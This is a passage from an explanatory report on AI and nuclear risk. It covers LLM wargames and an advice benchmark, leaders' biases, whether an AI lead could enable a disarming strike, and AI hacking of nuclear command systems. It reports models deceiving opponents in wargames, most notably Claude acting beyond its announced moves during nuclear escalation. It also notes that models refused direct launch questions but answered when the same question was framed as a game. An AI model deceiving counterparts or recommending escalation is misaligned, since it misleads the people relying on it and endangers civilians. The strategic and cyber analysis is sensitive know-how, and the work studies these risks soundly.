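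The models saw only descriptions of these options, but each option had a hidden number, such as 80 for a full conventional assault, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the option with the higher number gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

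In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, which slightly overstates it, because two of the options above 450 are only threats against cities. Three times, models made such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be closer to 80 percent.

No model chose a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Nuclear moves, including threats, led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

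| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Deliberate choices of all-out nuclear war | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Claude misled its opponents most methodically. At the bottom of the escalation ladder, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which built trust. Between 200 and 500 on the ladder, a range that includes nuclear threats and the first nuclear strike, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time.

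Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. It reached 450 in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a contest for mineral rights that ended on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn and used a tactical nuclear weapon, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In other games, the accident rule twice raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the effect of the deadline alone is uncertain.

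### How much did the rules matter?

Some of the prompts come close to recommending a nuclear attack. In one scenario, the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", and failure to act first means certain destruction. In another, losing means the execution or imprisonment of the leadership, and the prompt includes the words "all options must be considered". In a third, backing down will drive allies away.

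The scoring also rewards escalation. A side that makes a concession while its opponent attacks loses territory on that turn. Threats against cities count for much less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wants such a threat to have its full effect has a reason to use one. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities do not affect who wins. All-out nuclear war automatically ends a game only if both sides choose it on the same turn.

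Payne replies that different models behaved very differently when given the same prompts, whichever country they played. This is good evidence that the prompts did not fully determine the models' behaviour, and that it matters which model a government uses. But it does not show that any of the models would recommend nuclear weapons as readily under other rules.

The models also faced no real consequences, and describing a decision as a game can change how they behave. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a dispute between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. All nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

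This makes it risky to use a model's advice in wargames to predict its advice in a real crisis. It also means that refusals offer little protection in a military headquarters, where planners run wargames as part of their job.

### Do models escalate when they advise?

An adviser recommends a course of action, which other people can object to, but a leader makes the choice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models as advisers. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises. They varied the countries and wording and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

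In the crises, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, 8 to 22 percent of the time depending on the model.

Payne's 95 percent is the share of games in which either side went that far at least once, while Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2 percent is a share of individual answers. Payne lists 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. If both sides had also gone that far on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, so Payne's rate per choice was between 4 and 11 percent.

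That is still higher than in the benchmark, and the difference is larger if threats count too. At least 41 percent of the choices in Payne's games were nuclear moves of some kind, compared with 8 to 23 percent of the benchmark's answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference in its behaviour must come largely from the situation and the rules. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which rule mattered most.

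The recommendations were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis prompt only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31 percent) and least often when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, because nuclear states have different doctrines.

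The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. Some models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two allied governments could therefore ask the same model the same question and get different advice if it reasoned in a different language for each.

Multiple choice is an artificial way to ask for advice, and it leaves out much of diplomacy. In a small follow-up, models could answer "none of the above" and propose something else. They did so in 12 of 64 crisis answers. These proposals tended to combine the listed options or add conditions to them, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more or less cautious than a president's staff.

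Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, that abstract games like Payne's reveal little about how a real war would escalate. Keay simulated a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. The model could draw on doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, and had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Over hundreds of runs, countries tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage.

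The article gives no rates. Human exercises with similar results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the model's material included wargame findings. But the result is compatible with Payne's, since his models also stopped short of all-out war in most games. Both studies suggest that today's models might treat a limited nuclear strike as a reasonable option, which no government has done in practice since 1945, but neither supports the idea that they rush to destroy cities.

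### Human blind spots

These simulations leave out the person who receives the advice. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could cause a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

One such blind spot is psychic numbing. People care a great deal about one death, but their concern hardly grows as deaths rise from thousands to millions. Another is the prominence effect, in which a goal that is easy to defend, such as national security, overrides all other considerations. Quist's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* describes an earlier paper in which Slovic and Lin applied both ideas to nuclear decisions. In a book chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) also warned that fast, intuitive reactions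 may be the worst way to make such decisions.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American military deaths rose.

A model's summary could trigger this reaction even if everything in it were true. Suppose it opens with estimates that an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike would kill none, but doesn't mention the foreign civilians the strike would kill until page four. A human adviser could write the same memo, but a model used by many offices could repeat the pattern in hundreds of memos. A government could also instruct the model to present all the expected deaths together, which might make leaders less prone to numbing than they are now.

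McDermott (2026) adds three biases: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do) and the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement too much because the evidence seems to fit together). She notes that dictators who rule personally can act on these biases more freely, because institutions and public opinion restrain them less. Their staff might also be the most afraid to correct an AI that agrees with the leader.

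There is good evidence that these biases exist, but much less that AI makes them worse. The survey experiments measured the biases, not the influence of an AI adviser. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change people's decisions, which would test Slovic and Lin's argument more directly.

### When the advice is usually right

A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about the Chinese ship. Its users would then have more reason to trust it and, as with warning systems, would probably check it less. Officers could still easily check a claim about a ship's cargo against the evidence, but they would have no record to consult for a claim about what an enemy leader intends.

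In Payne's games, a model that usually forecast its opponent's moves well could still fail at a critical moment. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 percent of the time, and were too low by 200 points or more only 6 percent of the time. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without carrying them out, so Claude predicted nothing worse than a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice made a similar mistake about GPT-5.2.

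The forecasters had read GPT-5.2's record correctly, but the model behaved differently once it was about to lose, as human leaders may too. A good record in calmer months is therefore a poor guide to how well an adviser will perform in a crisis.

Persuasive advice also makes it harder to notice that a model's answers are inconsistent. Someone who asks once gets one recommendation with a fluent explanation, and cannot tell that a second attempt might have produced the opposite. Staff could ask the question many times and show the leader how the answers divided. But agreement among the answers would not prove that the advice was safe. In the benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

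A persuasive model could also hold a leader back. In the scenario where the models were practically told to strike first, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. A president under pressure from generals might welcome that argument from an adviser with a strong record. But Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which models may lack. If so, models would show restraint only as long as the argument for it still seemed the best one.

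Even a model with no goals of its own could gain a good deal of influence. If it has been right nineteen times out of twenty, a president who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have trouble justifying that decision. Officials may then treat its recommendation as the default, although nobody has formally given it authority. As a precaution, a human team could write its own assessment and options before seeing the model's. This would take time, and the team would be most tempted to skip it in a fast-moving crisis, or after years in which the model's version had usually been better.

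## Could a lead in general AI let one state destroy another's nuclear forces?

AI that advises leaders can change their decisions, but it leaves their enemy able to retaliate. A large enough lead in general AI might remove that ability.

According to an article in Lawfare, if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world. If deterrence fails, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins, because states will take big risks to keep their ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which the leading state has overwhelming drones and cyberweapons but its rivals keep their nuclear deterrent, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the rivals lose that deterrent.

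Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a strategic monopoly is possible by the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that this is unlikely, and made the case at greater length in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. James Fearon is even more doubtful in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

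### What a disarming strike must achieve

Pimpale lists six things that an attacker must do, all at the same time:

- stop the enemy from launching on warning
- find and destroy every missile submarine
- find and destroy every mobile launcher
- destroy every silo
- shoot down any missiles that the enemy still manages to fire
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Better missile defence makes the rest easier, because the attacker can afford to miss a few weapons.

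General AI could do some of this work directly, for example by searching satellite images. It could also speed up the design of sensors and interceptors, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it could do the same for narrow military AI.

The difficulty of destroying a state's nuclear forces depends heavily on whether that state expects an attack. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers sit at known airfields, and only a few submarines are at sea. In a crisis, when leaders have more reason to order an attack, it is harder to carry out because the launchers scatter and more submarines leave port.

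### How sure could an attacker be?

Suppose an enemy has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of destroying all ten.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 submarines | 95% | 86% |
| 10 submarines | 95% | 60% |
| 10 submarines | 99.9% | 99% |
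| 100 mobile launchers | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99.99% | 99% |

To be 99 percent confident of destroying all the submarines, and equally confident of destroying all 100 launchers, an attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each submarine and about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. Its chance of destroying both groups completely would still be only 98 percent.

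But the chances are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the attacker finds all ten submarines by the same method, which works against all of them 95 percent of the time and against none of them the other 5 percent. Each submarine still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the attacker now destroys all ten 95 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if the chances were independent. When the method fails, the enemy keeps its whole fleet. Correlation therefore makes complete success more likely and failure much worse, although the average number of surviving submarines is still 0.5.

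Correlation also limits how confident an attacker can be. If there is a 3 percent chance that the enemy has learned to defeat the detection method, better weapons cannot raise the chance of success above 97 percent. The attacker would also have trouble estimating that chance, since the enemy would keep its countermeasure secret.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula in which the prize needed to justify a strike shrinks as the chance of success rises. If the attacker loses 100 units from retaliation and 1 from the attack itself, a strike with a 60 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 68 units, compared with about 2 units at 99 percent.

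### Submarines

Researchers know many ways to detect a submarine, and each has a serious limit. Pimpale reviews these methods, among others:

| Method | What it can detect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Active sonar | Echoes from the hull, at perhaps 50 to 100 km | The sound reveals the searching ship |
| Magnetic sensors | The steel hull, at about 6 km with a Chinese device | The signal fades very quickly with distance |
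| Radar satellites | The wake on the surface | The wake is faint if the submarine is deep or slow |
| Laser satellites | The hull, down to about 200 metres | Cloud blocks the laser |

Magnetic fields weaken with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range and a thousand times as sensitive to increase it tenfold. Neither kind of satellite can see through sea ice.

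Pimpale does not expect any one method of finding submarines to be enough. He thinks AI could combine them, because much of the remaining work is software, such as separating faint signals from noise and steering underwater drones to follow a submarine after another method has detected it. He estimates that a state with strong enough AI could learn to locate nearly all of a rival's submarines within two to four years.

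Tom Stefanick examined many of the same technologies in a 2025 study that both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, and concluded that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that this may be right if both sides advance together, but he thinks a state with much better AI could get many years ahead. Much of the disagreement between Pimpale and Stefanick is therefore about how large the gap in AI will become.

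An attacker that finds a submarine must also strike it quickly or use several weapons. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern submarine within about 2.25 miles. If a submarine moves at ten miles an hour and the weapon arrives ten minutes after the last sighting, the submarine is at most 1.7 miles away, so one weapon is enough. After 30 minutes, it could be five miles away in any direction. Covering that area would take at least five weapons, and more in practice because the circular blast areas must overlap to avoid leaving gaps. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that needing so many weapons would be a particular problem for China, which has only about 600 warheads.

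Winter-Levy suggests that a state whose submarines are being hunted could respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jamming sensors, or sabotaging those that the attacker places in contested waters. Russia and China keep their submarines close to home, where their navies can protect them, but the water there is often shallow, which makes wakes easier to see. American submarines hide in the deep ocean. Fearon cites a suggestion by his colleague Andrew Lim that states could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, if the oceans ever became transparent.

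### Mobile launchers

Pimpale considers mobile launchers much easier to find because they are large trucks on roads. Commercial radar satellites can already spot moving trucks at night and through cloud. The United States plans to begin launching satellites in 2028 that would eventually watch for such trucks continuously.

AI would help mainly by analysing the images. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training AI. Better analysis would also let the attacker use fewer warheads, because there would be a smaller area to bombard.

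Hiding a truck is cheap, however. Pimpale expects the two sides to keep responding to each other:

1. The launchers' owner covers remote roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric, which takes weeks to months and blocks both radar and cameras.
2. The attacker launches satellites that can detect engine exhaust seeping through the covers.
3. The owner seals and ventilates the tunnels, or switches to electric launchers.

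Eventually, the launchers would be confined to something like the tunnel networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and rejected. They would be hard to destroy, but no longer cheap or able to hide anywhere on an ordinary road network.

A state could also use decoys. If it adds 900 decoys to its 100 launchers, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to hit all 1,000 vehicles. Even if AI correctly recognises each real launcher 99 percent of the time, the attacker still misses one launcher on average and has only a 37 percent chance of recognising all 100.

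Lalwani adds that in a crisis a state could destroy some of the satellites and move its launchers through the gap in coverage, but this would be highly provocative. Mesh and decoys are less provocative, and a state can build them without advanced AI.

### Silos

Silos are the easiest targets to find, but their missiles can also be launched fastest in response. Accurate missiles already make silos vulnerable, so AI matters more for how many people an attack on them would kill. A 1986 study estimated that fallout alone from half-megaton warheads exploding on American silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people.

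More accurate missiles need less explosive power to destroy a silo. Pimpale calculates that a missile that typically lands within 50 metres of a silo could destroy it with a five-kiloton warhead. Within 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. He thinks AI could make missiles this accurate, since improving guidance is mostly software work. He also thinks an attack with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders who recoiled from the older war plans might then consider such an attack.

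An attack can keep the death toll low only if the attacker knows exactly where to aim. A launcher in a garrison is as easy to hit as a silo, but if a launcher might have driven several miles since the last image, the attacker would still need large warheads or many small ones to destroy it. The low death toll therefore depends on surprising the other state in peacetime, while its launchers are in garrison, and the attack's feasibility depends on the same surprise.

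The attacker must also hit the silos before the missiles launch. Pimpale thinks this depends least on AI, because submarines near the coast can already strike within about ten minutes. Hacking might delay the enemy's response. But he considers coordinating the attack the biggest uncertainty. Submarines, bombers and missile crews would need months of preparation, and a single leak could put the enemy on alert. Its launchers would then disperse, and its submarines would go to sea.

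### Missile defence

Missile defence has to stop whatever the enemy can still fire after a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead, according to Pimpale. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to about 96 percent if their misses are independent, but then the United States can engage only eleven warheads. Its chance of stopping all eleven is about 63 percent, and one surviving submarine could fire dozens of warheads.

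Decoys are a large part of the problem for missile defense. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. AI might learn to tell them apart by small differences in heat or radar reflection. Pimpale also suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a balloon slightly off course but hardly move a warhead. Winter-Levy expects rivals to respond by staging misleading missile tests, so that an AI trained on the data learns the wrong signs.

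A defender can avoid the decoys by hitting the missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases them. The engine burns for only a few minutes, so the interceptors have to be in orbit already, and at any moment most of them will be over the wrong part of the Earth. In a rough calculation, Pimpale assumes 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile fired from one place, and 100,000 for a salvo of ten.

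Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that small nuclear devices could be smuggled in, just as huge quantities of drugs enter countries that try hard to stop them. Russia's Poseidon torpedo would also avoid missile defence, but Pimpale is less convinced by this option because sonar near coastal cities could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could intercept it. Smuggling is harder to rule out, but a state would have to place the devices before the war, and each one would add to the risk of discovery.

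### Could automated engineering reverse the costs?

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive, and that AI could change that. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a state can overwhelm its enemy's defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would switch to the side building interceptors.

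Whether a lead in general AI could let one state destroy another's nuclear forces depends on how far AI can cut the cost, how quickly factories can build the hardware, whether the hardware works without a full test, and whether the other state has similar AI.

**Labour costs.** Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on management, sales and legal work, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on making and launching rockets.

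If AI made all the research and office work free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold cut would also require removing about 70 to 80 percent of production costs, and the hundredfold cut in Pimpale's example would require removing about 97 or 98 percent.

He replies that the price of parts also includes a lot of intellectual labour. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. This makes a tenfold saving more believable, but a hundredfold saving would still require extremely cheap manufacturing.

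The detailed forecast in his longer assessment is less dramatic. He expects the price of an American ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but thinks an efficient company could reach a quarter of today's price without AI, so AI would account for about a further sixfold cut. Each interceptor also sits in a $21 million silo, which AI would hardly make cheaper. With the silo included, the cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a factor of four. The reduction could be larger if several interceptors shared a launch site.

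The cost of the space-based system depends heavily on launch prices. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost $10 billion to build and another $10 billion to launch, assuming that new reusable rockets cut the launch price from about $1,600 per kilogram to $100. At today's price, launching them would cost $160 billion. By comparison, Winter-Levy cites a possible American plan costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

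Even at Pimpale's prices, the cost-exchange ratio for this system is poor. Each interceptor costs $200,000 to build and launch, and each extra missile fired from the same place requires 10,000 more interceptors, for a total of $2 billion. The same interceptors can protect against missiles fired from elsewhere, so the ratio is better if the surviving weapons are far apart. But a state that feared such a system could keep its submarines close together, as Pimpale acknowledges, although this would make them easier to find.

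AI can design an interceptor much faster than a factory can make 100,000 of them. Pimpale estimates that building missile defences that could handle a weakened retaliation would take three to five years. He warns that workers learn much of what they know about manufacturing on the job and rarely write it down. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI cannot shorten them, it can speed up the whole project at most fivefold, however fast it does the rest.

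Engineers can test one interceptor against one missile, but nobody can rehearse the whole attack. Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to work the first time. Simulations would help, but they would depend on guesses about how the enemy would behave and what it had hidden. AI might improve those guesses without giving leaders any way to check by how much.

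Pimpale's price of $1 million per missile assumes that the lagging state gets no savings from AI. If older AI cut that price tenfold to $100,000, the missile would cost the same as the leading state's interceptor, even after the leading state's hundredfold saving. Decoys would also become cheaper.

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, and that turning a sufficient lead into a disarming strike would take two to five years. China would therefore probably have comparable AI long before the United States finished preparing the strike, unless the American lead became much larger or lasted much longer. He thinks it might, because governments could stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies, and the better AI could help build its successor.

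The argument therefore shows how AI could make a disarming strike cheaper, but not that the savings would be large enough or come soon enough. It is strongest for satellites and software, and weakest for a missile shield that has to stop nearly every incoming missile.

### Deception and problems that may stay hard

Better AI would also help states hide their nuclear forces. Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 report, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that states could use AI to improve military deception. AI could design more convincing decoys, plan false movements and work out which signals an enemy's software relies on. An attacker would then have to allow for tricks it had never seen.

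Geist goes further and argues that some of the calculations behind a disarming strike may be intractable, meaning that no realistic computer could finish them. He applies this argument to sensor fusion, which combines many sensors' readings into a single picture. Fearon largely agrees.

For example, suppose three sensors each detect 20 vehicles, and software has to work out which readings belong to the same vehicle. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them. Software can rule out most of these quickly, but with three or more sensors, no known method always finds the best match quickly. Decoys enormously increase the number of possible matches.

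This does not make a strike impossible. Computers often find very good answers to problems of this kind without checking every possibility, and Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. But a very good answer may not be enough for an attacker who must not miss a single launcher, and the defender can deliberately create cases that are hard to solve.

A lack of information would limit an AI more reliably. If a launcher crew chooses its next hiding place by tossing a coin, no AI can know the result beforehand. It could still see the launcher move afterwards, so randomness protects against prediction better than against constant surveillance. States would need to conceal their launchers as well as move them randomly.

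Fearon warns that if people can credit AGI with any ability they imagine, no defence will ever seem good enough. An AI that could control the minds of enemy commanders would defeat almost any nuclear force, but it would also create problems much bigger than nuclear strategy. Fearon shows that an attacker would need several breakthroughs and would have to trust all of them without having tested them in a nuclear war, though he does not rule out an unknown method of detection.

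### Is AI progress faster than adaptation?

Winter-Levy considers it most important to compare how fast AI progress produces military advantages with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantages come faster, the state enters a window of vulnerability, a period when its forces are less safe than usual. This can happen even when AI progress is slow, if the government responds more slowly still.

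The United States probably had a smaller window of this kind during the Cold War, when its navy succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines. Winter-Levy cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a much larger hypothetical jump, in which the United States had modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers.

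Some defences take much less time than others. Pimpale gives these estimates for a world with strong AI:

| Project | Who needs it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Covers for launcher roads | Lagging state | Weeks to months |
| New surveillance satellites | Leading state | At least 1–2 years |
| Locating nearly all submarines | Leading state | 2–4 years |
| Defence against a weakened retaliation | Leading state | 3–5 years |
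| New submarines | Lagging state | 5–7 years at best |

These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a lagging state could protect its launchers in time but not replace its submarines. It would have to protect its existing boats with decoys, escorts and different patrol routes. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes the same point about the United States. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Its designers could not have planned for detection methods that AI might discover in the 2030s.

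A rival could see new satellites and interceptors, but it might not detect a breakthrough in analysing existing data. The United States already has huge stores of satellite images and intercepted signals. Suppose American analysts used a new model to discover that one type of fuel truck always left a Chinese base an hour before the launchers did. They could immediately start predicting the launchers' movements, without building anything that China could see. China would have no particular reason to change its routine, so the method could keep working for years.

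Even after such a breakthrough, an attacker that knew where the launchers were would still have to find the submarines and stop any missiles already in flight. A state that kept its advantage secret could not use it to frighten an enemy into making concessions, and revealing it would invite countermeasures. States can partly protect themselves by regularly changing their routines, even if they have no evidence that anyone has worked them out.

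Some AI researchers expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could change their assessment, but they still expect armed forces to need time to test new methods, build equipment and change their plans. This delay protects the lagging state only while its rival is preparing, and the lagging state's own bureaucracy may be just as slow. A long delay is much more reassuring if the lagging state knows about its rival's discovery.

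### Does destroying 90 percent matter?

An attacker might settle for destroying most of an arsenal. Winter-Levy describes two views of how much this would help. The more common view among academics is that destroying 90 percent of the weapons is not much better than destroying none, because the rest could still devastate the attacker's cities. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US government policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think that a state able to limit the damage can make more believable threats.

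Suppose an enemy has 300 warheads and an attack destroys 270. If the attacker's missile defence has a 96 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining 30, about one gets through on average, and there is a 29 percent chance that none does. Without missile defence, up to 30 could land. Missile defence could therefore save millions of lives, but the attacker would still probably lose a city.

In the formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, attacking becomes less irrational as the loss from a failed strike shrinks. If a strike has a 60 percent chance of success and failure means a loss of 100, attacking is rational only if the prize exceeds 68. If damage limitation reduces that loss to 20, the prize need only exceed 15.

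Both schools could therefore be right in different situations. In peacetime, a leader has little reason to start a war in which the country will probably lose a city, even if many others are spared. But a leader who believes the enemy is about to launch anyway may see great value in destroying 90 percent of its weapons first. Fearon similarly thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis.

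The dispute also affects how much a leading state could gain without fighting. Pimpale thinks a lagging state might give in if it believed it could no longer retaliate. The leading state would have less leverage if it could only partly remove that ability. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success forcing it to give up things it cares about. A country that could still destroy one or two American cities might resist just as firmly.

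### Which states would be most exposed?

China has the best chance of keeping up with the United States, because it has its own AI industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, even after winning the race to AGI. China could use its own AI to build more weapons and hide them better, and each improvement would give it time to make the next.

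Russia has far more warheads and a more varied arsenal, but hardly any advanced AI of its own. According to the post, Russia's deterrent is likely to last for a while and then weaken as other economies pull ahead, unless a country such as China supplies it with computing power and models. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on freely available models several years behind the best, though these might still be good enough to help design decoys and plan random movements.

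Smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable because they have fewer weapons and usually fewer ways to deliver them. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding them would threaten its whole arsenal, though it has an ally with many more weapons. North Korea has a much smaller arsenal than Russia or China and no comparable AI industry, so a large American lead would probably endanger North Korea's forces long before it endangered Russia's or China's.

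## What would AI skilled at hacking change for nuclear command systems?

An attacker that cannot find every submarine might instead try to keep them from receiving the order to retaliate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the hardest to assess. But an intruder could do serious harm without coming close to blocking an order.

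### How good AI had become at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure important software first. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model, working on its own, found and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. At building exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl,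 one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, the model found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated networks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model took over a small company's network in three of ten attempts, a job that would take a person about 20 hours. It failed a test on a network built around industrial machinery, though Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed that test in three of ten attempts.

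GPT-6.2 Astra later solved the institute's much harder Zero Energy range at a median cost of $168 per success, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI had spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time it was used.

### Would this work on a nuclear network?

Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results do not show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

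The most sensitive military networks are also isolated from the internet. In the tests, AI agents worked by trial and error, forming a hypothesis, trying it and building new tools when it failed. But an agent outside an isolated network cannot see whether an attempt has worked, so it would have to do most of the work beforehand, using whatever spies had learned about the target.

Malware can still reach an isolated network. Around 2009, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control network had no internet connection. Someone probably carried the worm in on a portable drive.

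Old equipment can both hinder and help an attacker. The United States used eight-inch floppy disks in one nuclear command system until 2019. An AI model would have little to study when software is rare and secret, but that software may contain flaws that nobody has looked for in decades, and replacing it is slow. Modernisation will fix some of those flaws but also add more software and more connections.

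The contractors, bases and supply depots around NC3 are easier targets than its core, since many of them run ordinary office networks. The NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British organisations' networks. The tests are therefore good evidence about the risk to these surrounding networks, but only weak evidence about the risk to NC3's core.

### Blocking the order to retaliate

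To prevent retaliation, an attacker relying on hacking alone would have to block every route an order could travel. Winter-Levy and Lalwani name three obstacles.

Redundancy is the first obstacle to hacking nuclear command systems. Nuclear states use several networks with different frequencies and software, and some parts may be barely digital. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so an attacker that failed to hack the systems inside could not rely on bombing them instead.

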